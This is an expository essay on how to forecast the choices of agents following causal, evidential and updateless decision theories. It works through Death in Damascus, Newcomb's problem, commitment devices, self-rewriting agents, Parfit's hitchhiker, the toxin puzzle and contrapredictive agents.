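Both agents approach 0.4375, although they would have gone to different cities if they had acted immediately. Each act looks worse as the agent becomes more confident that it will perform it, so the agent moves towards the single crossing point unless it starts out certain of its choice. In that case its credence in the other act stays at 0, because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0. Newcomb's problem also has a unique end point, but there the agent settles on one act. Two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the agent's credence in two-boxing rises towards 1.

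In other cases, each act looks better as the agent becomes more confident of doing it, so the starting credence determines the outcome even if the agent deliberates. Gallow discusses someone who can spend their life savings on armour before facing a deadly danger. The danger normally kills 90% of people without armour and 10% of people with it, but an oracle the person trusts has foreseen that they will survive. If they buy the armour, it probably saves their life, whereas if they don't, their survival shows that they didn't need it. Let life be worth 10 and the savings 1, and let b be the person's credence that they will buy. Under CDT, buying is worth 9 + b and not buying is worth 11 − 9b, which are equal when b is 0.2. Someone who starts above 0.2 becomes more confident of buying as they deliberate, and ends up buying, while someone who starts below it ends up not buying. An EDT agent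 compares surviving without its savings, worth 10, with surviving and keeping them, worth 11, and doesn't buy.

A forecaster may also have to know which beliefs the agent holds fixed as it deliberates. Joyce considers a case of Egan's in which an agent can shoot a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. The lesion also makes them more likely to shoot, so 70% of people with it shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Deliberation brings the agent to a credence of 0.5 that it has the lesion, because the two acts look equally good only at that credence. If the agent holds fixed how likely it is to have the lesion given each act, it ends up with a credence of 0.6 that it will shoot. If it instead holds fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, it ends up at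 0.4. Joyce prefers the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first.

### What a mixed end point lets one predict

An agent whose deliberation ends with credence 0.4375 that it will go to Aleppo has not chosen a city. Solomon describes two ways to interpret its final credences. They might be a mixed strategy, so that the agent goes to Aleppo with probability 0.4375. Or they might not constrain what it does next, in which case it is indifferent and simply picks. A forecaster can assign a probability to each act under the first interpretation, but can say only which acts are still possible under the second.

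The difference is largest when the equilibrium strongly favours one option. In another case from Egan, a man called Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. In Solomon's version, pressing is worth 100 if Paul is not a psychopath and −1,000 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Paul thinks he is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 5% likely if he does not. A CDT agent that acts on an initial credence of 0.05 that it is a psychopath values pressing at 45, and presses. A CDT agent that deliberates ends up with a credence of about 0.05 that it will press. On the mixed-strategy reading, it almost certainly won't press, but if it simply picks, the forecaster can't be confident of that. An EDT agent values pressing at −890 and doesn't press.

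Joyce's position lies between the two readings. He holds that the credences at equilibrium measure the strength of the agent's motives for each act. The agent will believe that people with its motives choose each act with the corresponding probability, but it need not believe this about itself. This helps a forecaster somewhat in predicting many similar agents, but much less in predicting a single one.

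The forecaster may be able to predict the result of an act without being able to predict the act. If Death is right 90% of the time whichever city the agent picks, the agent will probably die. The forecaster should expect it to get 0 from Aleppo or 10 from Damascus, although the agent values each act at 45. In a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the agent can also use a fair coin that will send it to one of the cities, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land. An EDT agent facing an infallible Death uses the coin, because the coin gives it a 50% chance of surviving rather than none. The forecaster can predict this choice but not which city the agent will be in. Solomon says that a deliberating CDT agent ends up indifferent between the coin and the two cities.

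### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

This account of deliberation requires the agent to have credences about its own acts while deciding between them. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that a rational agent should have no such credences. Their view is usually known by Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends two theses about an agent choosing among options. The weak thesis is that the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that it should not assign probabilities to the options.

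Levi derives the strong thesis from an argument about betting. Suppose an agent strictly prefers act a to act b, and someone offers it a bet that pays 10 units of utility if it chooses a. The agent can accept the bet and then choose a, so it gains at any price below 10. The bet's fair price is therefore 10, the same as if the payoff were certain. If the agent's credences match its betting rates, it must be certain that it will choose a. It then cannot regard b as a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis b was never one of its options. The same reasoning eliminates the inferior options from every decision, leaving a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi accepts that this is not a contradiction, but he thinks it would make the theory pointless, so he gives up the agent's credences about its options. He allows that an agent could have such credences if it didn't use them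 to set betting rates or calculate expected utilities, but he and Spohn both think they would be useless for deliberation.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that an agent willing to choose a and bet on it together might well refuse the bet by itself if it doubts that it will choose a. Levi answered that an agent in control of its choice can't have such doubts about the package, and that someone who can only take or leave the bet isn't deliberating about a. Their disagreement is partly about what a credence is. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, Liu and Price argue that disagreements about the thesis are often terminological. The thesis holds in a model that defines credences by behaviour, in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, but fails in a trivial extension of that model. They trace Joyce's rejection of the thesis to how he chooses to use words such as "intention", "prediction"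 and "belief".

Some of the examples in Hájek (2016), *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, are harder to dismiss as a dispute about words. A diner who is still choosing a wine can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. Someone weighing two job offers will naturally think they are more likely to accept one if its salary rises by $10,000. Hájek also points out that gaps in an agent's credences about his own actions would spread to other propositions. Suppose a man believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go while he is deciding, he can't have a credence that she will be worried either.

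The same would happen in Death in Damascus. The agent's credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8x, so an agent with no value for x could only place it between 0.1 and 0.9. The expected utility from CDT's formula could then be anywhere from 0 to 80 for Aleppo and from 10 to 90 for Damascus, so the forecaster could not rank them. EDT's formula uses only probabilities conditional on each act, so an EDT agent could accept the strong thesis and still stay in Damascus.

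The weak thesis is also disputed. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) argues that people can be certain of what they will decide and still have to decide it. Hieronymi imagines a woman whose best friend confidently predicts that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and so believes the prediction, but she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to and has not decided. As she comes round to adopting, her confidence in the prediction should only grow. Hieronymi distinguishes outcomes that are certain from outcomes the agent cannot change. A person may be unable to change a 30% risk of developing a genetic disease without being certain to develop it. The adoption is certain but depends entirely on the woman's decision. If Hieronymi is right, an agent can know what it will choose without losing its other options. Programs that can prove what they will do raise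 a separate difficulty.

The crowding-out thesis applies only to the agent's own credences, and its defenders accept that onlookers can have credences about what the agent will do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that if an agent is free to choose, its act can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it doesn't choose at random. Nothing in Death in Damascus requires this, because an onlooker who knew the agent's starting credence, its update rule and how it breaks ties could work out which city it would go to, at least if the agent doesn't hear the forecast and react to it.

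### When an EDT agent knows its own motives

Self-knowledge can change an EDT agent's choice by removing the evidence that its acts would otherwise provide. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes Ellery Eells's metatickle defence, which assumes that whatever allows the predictor in Newcomb's problem to foresee a rational agent's choice must influence that choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. An EDT agent that knows its own beliefs and desires is then like the one that had already taken a genetic test. Its choice gives it no further evidence about the opaque box, so it takes both boxes.

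The argument is a reason to doubt that EDT agents will always take one box, but it doesn't justify predicting that they will always take two. Skyrms showed that deliberation as Eells and Richard Jeffrey conceived of it does not reliably bring EDT and CDT into agreement. Huttegger changes one of Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions and gets agreement in more cases. The theories still conflict in some cases, but only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its choices. So a forecaster needs to know how well an EDT agent understands its own motives, and whether it thinks its act could still be evidence about what is in the box.

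### An agent that knows it follows CDT

Knowing its own decision theory can make an agent avoid situations where it would have to apply that theory. Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, says that an agent "embodies" a theory if it knows that it always chooses an option the theory recommends. He argues that no rational agent embodies CDT.

His argument starts from The Frustrater, a case he devised with Ian Wells. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has divided $100 between the boxes, as follows.

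| | Foresaw A | Foresaw B | Foresaw the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The boxes contain $100 between them, so CDT's values for A and B add up to $100 whatever the agent believes. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, so a CDT agent never takes the envelope. An EDT agent does take it, because if the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and divides his errors evenly, the agent values taking a box at only 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50.

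Now suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. Room 1 contains $35, and in Room 2 it will face the Frustrater. An agent that follows CDT knows that in Room 2 it would take A or B. While it is still outside, its later choice of a box is a future event rather than a present option, so it treats that choice as evidence of where the money is. It expects the box it takes to be empty, so it enters Room 1. Spencer also considers a less reliable Frustrater, with which Room 2 is worth $26 to the agent, still less than the $35 in Room 1.

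An agent that follows CDT without knowing that it does may choose Room 2 instead. Suppose it mistakenly gives probability e to taking the envelope, and expects almost nothing if it takes a box. It then expects about 40e from Room 2, which is more than 35 if e is above 0.875. In that case it enters Room 2, takes a box after all, and probably finds it empty. Both agents follow CDT at every step, so a forecaster can't tell which room an agent will enter without knowing whether the agent knows it follows CDT.

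Spencer's case against CDT depends on his Guaranteed Principle: a rational agent always prefers a decision where it knows that some option yields a given sum to one where it knows that every option yields less. Room 2 offers a certain $40, so a rational agent should prefer it to the $35 in Room 1. Spencer argues that if CDT is true, an agent that embodies it prefers Room 2. But such an agent in fact prefers Room 1, so he concludes that CDT is false.

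The premise that CDT agents ought to prefer Room 2 is questionable. Spencer defends the Guaranteed Principle by saying that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. He makes an exception for agents that expect to choose badly, such as someone with a lesion that makes them pick the worst option. But a causal decision theorist thinks that taking a box in Room 2 is rational, and that the Frustrater leaves almost nothing for people who do so. The extra options make such an agent worse off, because it takes a box instead of the $40. Two-boxers already accept that rational agents can do worse in Newcomb's problem, and they could accept the same here.

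The premise that CDT agents prefer Room 1 depends on what they treat as their options. If the agent could decide at the door to enter Room 2 and take box A, it would compare the value of that whole sequence with $35. A or B would be worth at least $50, so it would prefer Room 2. Spencer replies that the agent has no such extended options, because at the door it can only choose a room. Gerard Rothfus has proposed a version of CDT that evaluates plans and may avoid Room 1. An agent that enters Room 2 because of such a plan and then chooses by CDT's ordinary formula will still take a box.

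Perhaps the best reply on CDT's behalf is Solomon's, that a CDT agent may be averse to risk. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which the agent starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p², good but uncertain outcomes count for less than they do in ordinary expected utility. If the agent gives probability 0.5 to the Frustrater having predicted the envelope and 0.25 to its having predicted each box, each box is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25. The envelope is worth 40, so the agent takes it. An agent that expects to do this values Room 2 at $40 and goes in.

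But knowing what it will choose can lead this agent to choose differently. If it is certain that it will take the envelope, and the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, then it is 90% confident that each box contains $50. A box is now worth 50 × 0.95² + 50 × 0.05² = 45.25, more than the envelope. Solomon calculates that deliberation ends with the agent indifferent between all three options and about 85% confident that it will take the envelope. If it expects to choose with these probabilities, it has about a 13% chance of getting nothing, and Room 2 is worth only about 40 × 0.87² ≈ 30 to it, so it again prefers the $35.

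A more cautious agent, with r(p) = p⁵, values a box at about 38.7 even when it is certain it will take the envelope, so its choice is stable and it enters Room 2. The reply therefore works for agents that are risk-averse enough given their predictor's accuracy. We should still predict that an ordinary CDT agent that knows it follows CDT will enter Room 1. Spencer agrees that such an agent is right to protect itself from what it would do in Room 2, but says its mistake is to embody CDT.

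A CDT agent can also accept a guaranteed loss because it foresees its own later choice. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct scenarios in which CDT agents voluntarily lose money, and Spencer discusses another, adapted from Ahmed. In Spencer's scenario, a transparent box holds $10, and an opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, or a $50 debt if it predicted that the agent would take both. Before looking inside, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right. It can stake $75 to win $25 if the prediction was right, or $25 to win $75 if it was wrong.

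The agent knows it will bet on the predictor being right, because it thinks the predictor is much more than 75% reliable. With that bet, taking both boxes loses $15 whatever the opaque box holds. If c is the agent's credence that the opaque box holds $50, taking only that box has an expected value of 75c − 125(1 − c) dollars, which is worse than losing $15 if c is below 0.55. An agent that starts with c at one half and acts at once therefore takes both boxes and loses $15. Taking only the opaque box and betting against the predictor would have guaranteed it $25. Spencer regards both the bet and the choice of boxes as rational.

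## Listing the ways the agent can bind or change itself

The CDT agent outside Spencer's two rooms takes the $35 because it expects to pick an empty box in Room 2. Suppose someone offers it a machine that would make it take the envelope in Room 2 instead. With the machine, Room 2 is worth a guaranteed $40, so the agent goes in, and it would pay up to $5 for the machine. The machine gives the agent another option without changing its decision theory, its goals or its opinion of the Frustrater.

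An agent may be able to sign a contract, rewrite its own program, hand the choice to someone else, or choose by flipping a coin. A forecaster who considers only the options in the original problem can predict the wrong action despite knowing everything else about the agent.

### The price of a commitment

Suppose a CDT agent hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has made a forecast. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and someone offers the agent a device that will make it take only the opaque box. The predictor will know about the device and is just as accurate about agents that use one. Using the device now would help to cause the prediction, so CDT counts its effect on the opaque box:

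With the device: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Without it: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the device. After the predictor makes its forecast, the device can't change what is in the opaque box and would only make the agent leave $1,000 behind, so the agent would pay nothing for it. An agent already using one would pay up to $1,000 to be free of it.

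The price the agent will pay also depends on what it expects to do without the device. If it gives probability e to taking one box anyway, the device is worth $979,000 × (1 − e) to it. A CDT agent that is wrongly convinced it will one-box won't buy the device, and will then take both boxes.

If the agent doesn't know whether the predictor has made the forecast yet, a small chance of being in time is enough. Let s be its credence that the forecast is still to come. A free device is worth using when

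s × 979,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which means that s has to be above about 0.00102.

An EDT agent has no use for the device in the standard problem, because it will take one box without it. It needs the device if it will see what is in the boxes before it chooses. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes will bind itself to leave the $1,000 if it can do so before it looks. With the payoffs in Drescher's version, it would pay up to $990,010 − $11,000 = $979,010. It would pay this even if the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born, because binding itself would still be evidence that they contain more money. A CDT agent would refuse the same offer, because it can't influence a prediction made before its birth. But if the EDT agent already knew what was in the boxes when it came into existence, it would never have a reason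 to bind itself, and it would take both.

| | Commitment is useful in the standard problem | Commitment is useful with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | Until the prediction | Until the prediction |
| EDT agent | Never | Until it sees the contents |
| UDT agent | Never | Never |

Information can make an EDT agent want to bind itself even when the predictor doesn't control the payoffs. In a case Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever answer the agent hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So the agent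 always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose about $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win about $7. An EDT agent that can bind itself beforehand will therefore bind itself to bet on the Yankees, and would pay up to $14 to do so.

### Extra options and extra willpower

Meacham distinguishes two meanings of saying that an agent can bind itself. The agent might have extra acts available, each leading to the same outcome as following some plan would. Or it might have enough willpower to always carry out its plans. Only the extra acts help an agent that strictly follows CDT or EDT. Willpower makes no difference if the agent plans to do what its theory will recommend at each step, and an agent that carries out any other plan is not strictly following the theory.

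Meacham discusses a puzzle by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of size 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time, at shorter and shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. She thinks that her decision about one piece has no bearing on her decisions about the others. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the rest, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0.

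If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping, which lets her stay in Eden with almost the whole apple. CDT and EDT permit this but don't require it without further assumptions about her credences. Even a forecaster who knows that she will bind herself can't predict where she will stop, because a hundred and one pieces would have been slightly better than a hundred.

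Being able to bind itself can also change what an agent does from minute to minute. In a version of Death in Damascus that Meacham credits to Reed Richter, the man starts halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still outside. He decides each step separately. A CDT agent walks towards one city until it becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, then turns and walks towards the other. It goes back and forth for about four hours, until it has to head for the nearer city or be eaten. If it could bind itself, it would choose a city and walk straight there.

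Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that such results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents that can't bind themselves. Meacham disagrees, because adding the option to bind oneself produces a different decision problem. A forecaster therefore needs separate predictions for the problem with that option and the problem without it.

### What a CDT agent turns itself into

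A contract to take one box covers a single choice, but an agent that can rewrite its own program, or write the program of its successor, can settle all of its later choices at once.

Soares and Fallenstein ask which program a CDT agent would choose if it had to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. At time 1, the agent may rewrite itself. At time 2, someone copies it. At time 3, each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4, they play. The agent rewrites itself to cooperate at time 1 because this will cause both copies to cooperate, which is worth 2 to it instead of 1. If it hasn't done so by time 3, it won't, because it then treats the other copy's move as independent of its own and prefers to defect.

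More generally, they say that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to always do whatever would have been best according to the causal calculation at the moment of the rewrite. The resulting agent is called "Son-of-CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this successor takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out from that what successor it would write.

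Suppose the agent rewrites itself on a Monday. One predictor studied it on Sunday, and another will study it on Tuesday. The agent can still affect the second prediction, so it writes a successor that will take one box in the second predictor's game. It can't affect the first prediction, so it has the successor take both boxes in the first predictor's game, even if it is certain that the first predictor foresaw exactly what it would write.

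The same date matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The successor cooperates with a copy made on Tuesday, because Monday's rewrite helps determine what the copy does. It defects against a twin built separately on Sunday from the same plans. An LDT agent would cooperate with both if it knew they ran its procedure. Later rewrites don't change the date, because according to Arbital, any further agents the successor creates will care about the same original moment. A forecaster therefore needs to know when the CDT agent first changed itself.

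A CDT agent chooses a successor for the effects of having it, so its choice also depends on what it expects other agents to reward. Schwarz discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives the million to agents it believes are disposed to take both boxes. A CDT agent that expected to play only this game could leave itself as it was. If somebody rewarded agents for running a particular program, regardless of the choices it led to, a CDT agent would have a reason to write that program.

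### Whether capable agents all become LDT agents

The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. If every capable agent also ended up behaving like an LDT agent, a forecaster wouldn't need to know which theory the agent started with.

But an agent can stop using CDT without becoming an LDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent's successor would still do badly in problems that began before the rewrite. They also point out that anyone with the agent's original source code can create such a problem at any later time, for instance by using the code to decide whether to blackmail the agent.

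DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that agents face no clear pressure to adopt LDT. He accepts that a CDT agent will commit itself to one-boxing when this leads others to treat it better. The advantage comes from being an agent that others respond to favourably when they observe it, and CDT is enough for that. LDT also tells an agent to do things that would have helped if it had been able to influence others' expectations, even when it had no chance to. DiGiovanni thinks selection might work against agents that do these things if the actions leave them worse off.

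His example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A CDT agent that hears about the game before the predictor has studied the agent will commit to paying, since committing has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 with a perfect predictor. A CDT agent that first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails will refuse to pay. A UDT agent will pay in both cases.

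A commenter on DiGiovanni's post, interstice, answered that CDT agents who don't know which problems are coming have a reason to make a broad commitment to pay in any situation of this kind. They would then act like LDT agents, and without the commitment they would have fewer resources in expectation. DiGiovanni replied that he meant a case in which the agent had no opportunity to commit.

The mugging only weakly supports DiGiovanni's side. If the predictor is accurate, agents that pay without having committed also collect $10,000 on heads, so over many games they average $4,950 while the CDT agents get nothing. His argument is stronger where nobody's behaviour depended on whether the agent would pay, as when a bargainer makes a costly commitment that the other side can't see. The agent must also mistake the case for a real mugging, because an LDT agent would keep its $100 too if it knew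 that nobody had predicted its choice.

The disagreement is partly about what to call an agent that has bound itself. Another commenter suggested that CDT is being outcompeted if CDT agents often turn themselves into LDT agents. DiGiovanni compares such an agent to a consequentialist who follows strict rules because doing so has the best consequences, and who is still a consequentialist. In an example from Soares, a job candidate does better in interviews by resolving in advance to be bold, because the resolution gives her a confident manner. Soares infers that a CDT agent would have to stop reasoning causally during the interview. DiGiovanni says the agent has only removed the timid options and can still use CDT to choose among the rest. A forecaster can use either description, as long as the list of the candidate's possible actions leaves out the timid ones.

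Training can also push agents away from LDT. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about a common type of reinforcement learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. Under some assumptions, it can settle only on ratifiable policies, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes.

A CDT agent that can easily rewrite itself and expects to face many predictors will probably look like an LDT agent to anyone who begins studying it after it rewrites itself. But it will still behave like a CDT agent towards those who based their predictions on an earlier version. So we shouldn't assume that an agent will behave like an LDT agent just because it is capable.

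### Commitments, intentions and policies

Sometimes an agent needs to convince someone now of what it will do later. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a man whose car has broken down in the desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward if she drives him home, payable on arrival. He knows that he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. He can't lie convincingly, so she can see this too, and he spends the night in the desert.

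Parfit considers the objection that the man could decide to keep the promise, because that decision would get him home. He replies, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The man can form a sincere intention to pay only if he believes he might act on it.

In later versions, the hitchhiker will die if left in the desert. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that if he values his life at $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, the problem resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. CDT and EDT agents die in the desert because each knows it won't pay once it has been rescued. A UDT agent compares whole plans, and if the driver is good enough at reading faces, the agent chooses the plan of paying and carries it out.

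A CDT or EDT agent would also survive if it had a device that forced it to pay. If the driver judges correctly 99% of the time, the agent's expected value is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 with the device and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 without it. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,010 for the device, on top of the fare, as long as it could use the device before the driver decides.

The forecaster also needs to know how the commitment works. If the hitchhiker has signed a contract with a $5,000 penalty for not paying, CDT's formula still predicts that he will pay $1,000 in the city to avoid losing $5,000. If he has instead made himself trustworthy, he pays even though CDT recommends keeping the money. Parfit thinks people can change their motives in this way, for example by developing habits, and that a self-interested person who would benefit from the change should make it. He calls the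 later act irrational, even though it was rational to become someone who would do it. The forecaster should predict payment whether or not Parfit is right that the act is irrational.

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in their account by ten tomorrow morning. They don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

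By the afternoon, drinking the toxin can no longer affect the payment. A CDT agent that understands itself knows that it won't drink, so it can't form the intention and doesn't get the million. An EDT agent is in the same position, since it will already have seen whether the money has arrived. Either agent would gladly arrange to lose all its assets or be killed if it didn't drink, but the billionaire's contract rules out external incentives, hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. The problem is like Parfit's hitchhiker with no commitment device available. According to Kavka, intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The million gives the agent a reason to have the intention but no reason to drink.

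A UDT agent can get the million if the scanner detects what its decision procedure will do the next afternoon. The agent compares drinking, which is worth $1 million minus a day's illness, with not drinking, which is worth nothing, and chooses to drink. The next day it drinks the toxin even though the money is already in its account. A CDT agent with unusual goals might also drink it. Kavka mentions people who take such pride in keeping promises to themselves that they would never break one. If such a person promised themselves to drink the toxin, drinking would be their best option in the afternoon, so they could intend it the night before.

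An agent can follow a policy without being a UDT agent. Meacham describes a "cohesive" decision theory, which tells the agent to do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start of its life, whether or not it had the means to bind itself. If s is a strategy that assigns an act to every decision the agent could face, its value is

CoEU(s) = Σ P₀(w if s) · U₀(w)

where the sum runs over the ways the world could be, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The word "if" again has a causal and an evidential reading. Both versions take one box if the predictor studied the agent during its life. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the causal version takes both boxes and the evidential version takes one. So a forecaster who knows that an agent acts on a policy still has to know what the agent thinks that policy could affect.

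### Randomising

An agent may also be able to leave its choice to chance. Meacham defines a mixed act as a probability distribution over ordinary acts, where the probabilities don't depend on how those acts would turn out. In Death in Damascus, this means Death can't foresee how the agent's coin will land. The forecaster has to check that the agent has a randomizing device, which Meacham thinks people generally don't, and that the predictor can't anticipate its result. A program's random numbers don't help if the predictor can compute them too.

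The agent also has to follow the device's output. In the uneven version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 100 and going to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 10, so following a fair coin is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45. But if the coin comes up Aleppo and a CDT agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, it values going at 40 and staying in Damascus at 50, so it stays. If Death can foresee this, the coin doesn't protect the agent.

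A CDT agent would therefore want to bind itself to the coin before Death writes his appointment book. At that point it values the coin at 45 and staying free at 10 or less, because Death will probably find it if it stays free. Once Death has written the book, an agent that has finished deliberating values each city at 45, so it would pay nothing to be bound to the coin.

How much randomising helps in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor predicts. Suppose the agent can bind itself in advance to take one box with probability q. A predictor of single acts predicts whichever act is more probable, and fills the opaque box if that is one-boxing. If the agent uses a fair coin, the predictor can be right only half the time. If q is 0.51, the predictor always fills the box, and the agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $1,000,490, which is $490 more than it would get by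 always taking one box. A UDT agent, or a CDT agent that can bind itself before the prediction, would therefore choose q just above one half.

A predictor of probabilities forecasts q itself. If it fills the box with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

so every percentage point of two-boxing costs the agent $9,990, and it does best to take one box for certain. If the predictor fills the box only when q is 1, randomising is worth less than $1,000. Hiding the result of the coin toss doesn't help the agent in either case, because the predictor responds only to q.

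In Death in Damascus, Death can be in only one city, so even if he knows the exact probability that the agent will go to each, the best he can do is go to the more likely one. If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, Death has only a 50% chance of finding the agent.

### Working along the timeline

A forecaster can deal with all these options by putting them in order.

1. Draw a timeline. Mark when each predictor last gets information about the agent, when the agent makes its observations, and when it makes its choice. A forecast made on Tuesday from a scan taken on Sunday counts as a Sunday prediction, because nothing the agent does on Monday can affect it.
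2. Mark every point at which the agent could bind itself, rewrite itself, delegate the choice or arrange to randomise. Note what it would know about the problem at that point.
3. Go to the earliest of these points. Work out what the agent expects to do later if it stays as it is, and use this to find what staying free is worth to it. Compare that with the value of each commitment. For a CDT agent, include the effects of a commitment on later predictions only. For an EDT agent, also include what the commitment would indicate about earlier predictions, unless it already knows their results.
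4. If the agent commits itself, remove the options it has given up, or replace its decision procedure with the new one. Then go to the next point and repeat.

Suppose a predictor that is 99% accurate scans an agent on Tuesday, and the agent chooses between Newcomb's boxes on Friday. For $500,000, a lawyer offers to bind the agent to leaving the $1,000 behind. A CDT agent that hears about the game on Monday hires the lawyer, and can expect $990,000 − $500,000 = $490,000. If it first hears on Wednesday, it declines and takes both boxes, and the forecaster should expect it to leave with about $11,000. An EDT agent doesn't hire the lawyer on either day, because it will take one box anyway. But if the boxes are transparent and the EDT agent won't see them until Friday, it hires the lawyer on either day. A UDT agent never hires the lawyer, because it will leave the $1,000 behind anyway.

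## Allowing for the agent's reaction to the prediction

So far we have assumed that the agent doesn't hear the prediction. An agent that hears a prediction of its choice may choose differently. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem announces its prediction to an EDT agent just before the agent chooses. The agent now knows what the opaque box contains, so it takes both boxes whatever the prediction was, just as it does when the boxes are transparent. A prediction of one-boxing would have been correct if the predictor had kept quiet, but announcing it makes it wrong. If the predictor is going to announce its prediction, it has to predict two-boxing to be correct.

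Telling an agent what it is predicted to do often doesn't change what it does. A student who expects to do better by studying will still study after hearing a prediction that she will, and a CDT agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes whichever prediction it hears. The forecaster has to check whether hearing the prediction would change the agent's beliefs about its options, and whether the agent cares about the prediction itself.

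### An agent that wants to prove the forecaster wrong

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, discusses "contrapredictive" agents, which value proving the forecaster wrong more than any difference between their options. Suppose that coffee is worth 5 to an agent, tea is worth 3, and doing something unpredicted is worth another 4. If the forecaster predicts coffee, coffee is worth 5 and tea 7, so the agent drinks tea. If the forecaster predicts tea, tea is worth 3 and coffee 9, so the agent drinks coffee. Such an agent can follow CDT or EDT, because only its goals are unusual. If surprising the forecaster were worth only 1, the agent would drink coffee either way, and the forecaster could safely announce that prediction.

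Anyone who announces a definite forecast to a contrapredictive agent will be wrong. Scriven's main claim is that keeping the forecast secret doesn't always help. He assumes that the agent knows all the information the forecaster has, and can work out what it implies about the agent's choice before the agent has to choose. He then argues as follows:

1. Suppose the forecaster's information implies that the agent will choose a particular act, and that this is true.
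2. The agent has the same information, so it can draw the same conclusion.
3. It wants to prove the forecaster wrong, so it chooses another act.
4. The conclusion was therefore false, which contradicts the first step.

So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction. Scriven counts a secret prediction as a prediction, but not one that cannot be made.

The forecaster can't allow for the agent's contrariness by reversing the forecast, because the agent can duplicate the reversal and go against the final forecast. A third person who knows the forecast can do a little better by predicting that the agent won't do what the forecaster expects. This still leaves nine possible acts if the agent has ten options, but it identifies the act if there are only two, unless the agent also wants to prove the third person wrong. Scriven notes that the number of forecasters an agent can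 defy is at most one less than its number of options. For example, if the agent has two options and two forecasters predict different acts, one of them will be right.

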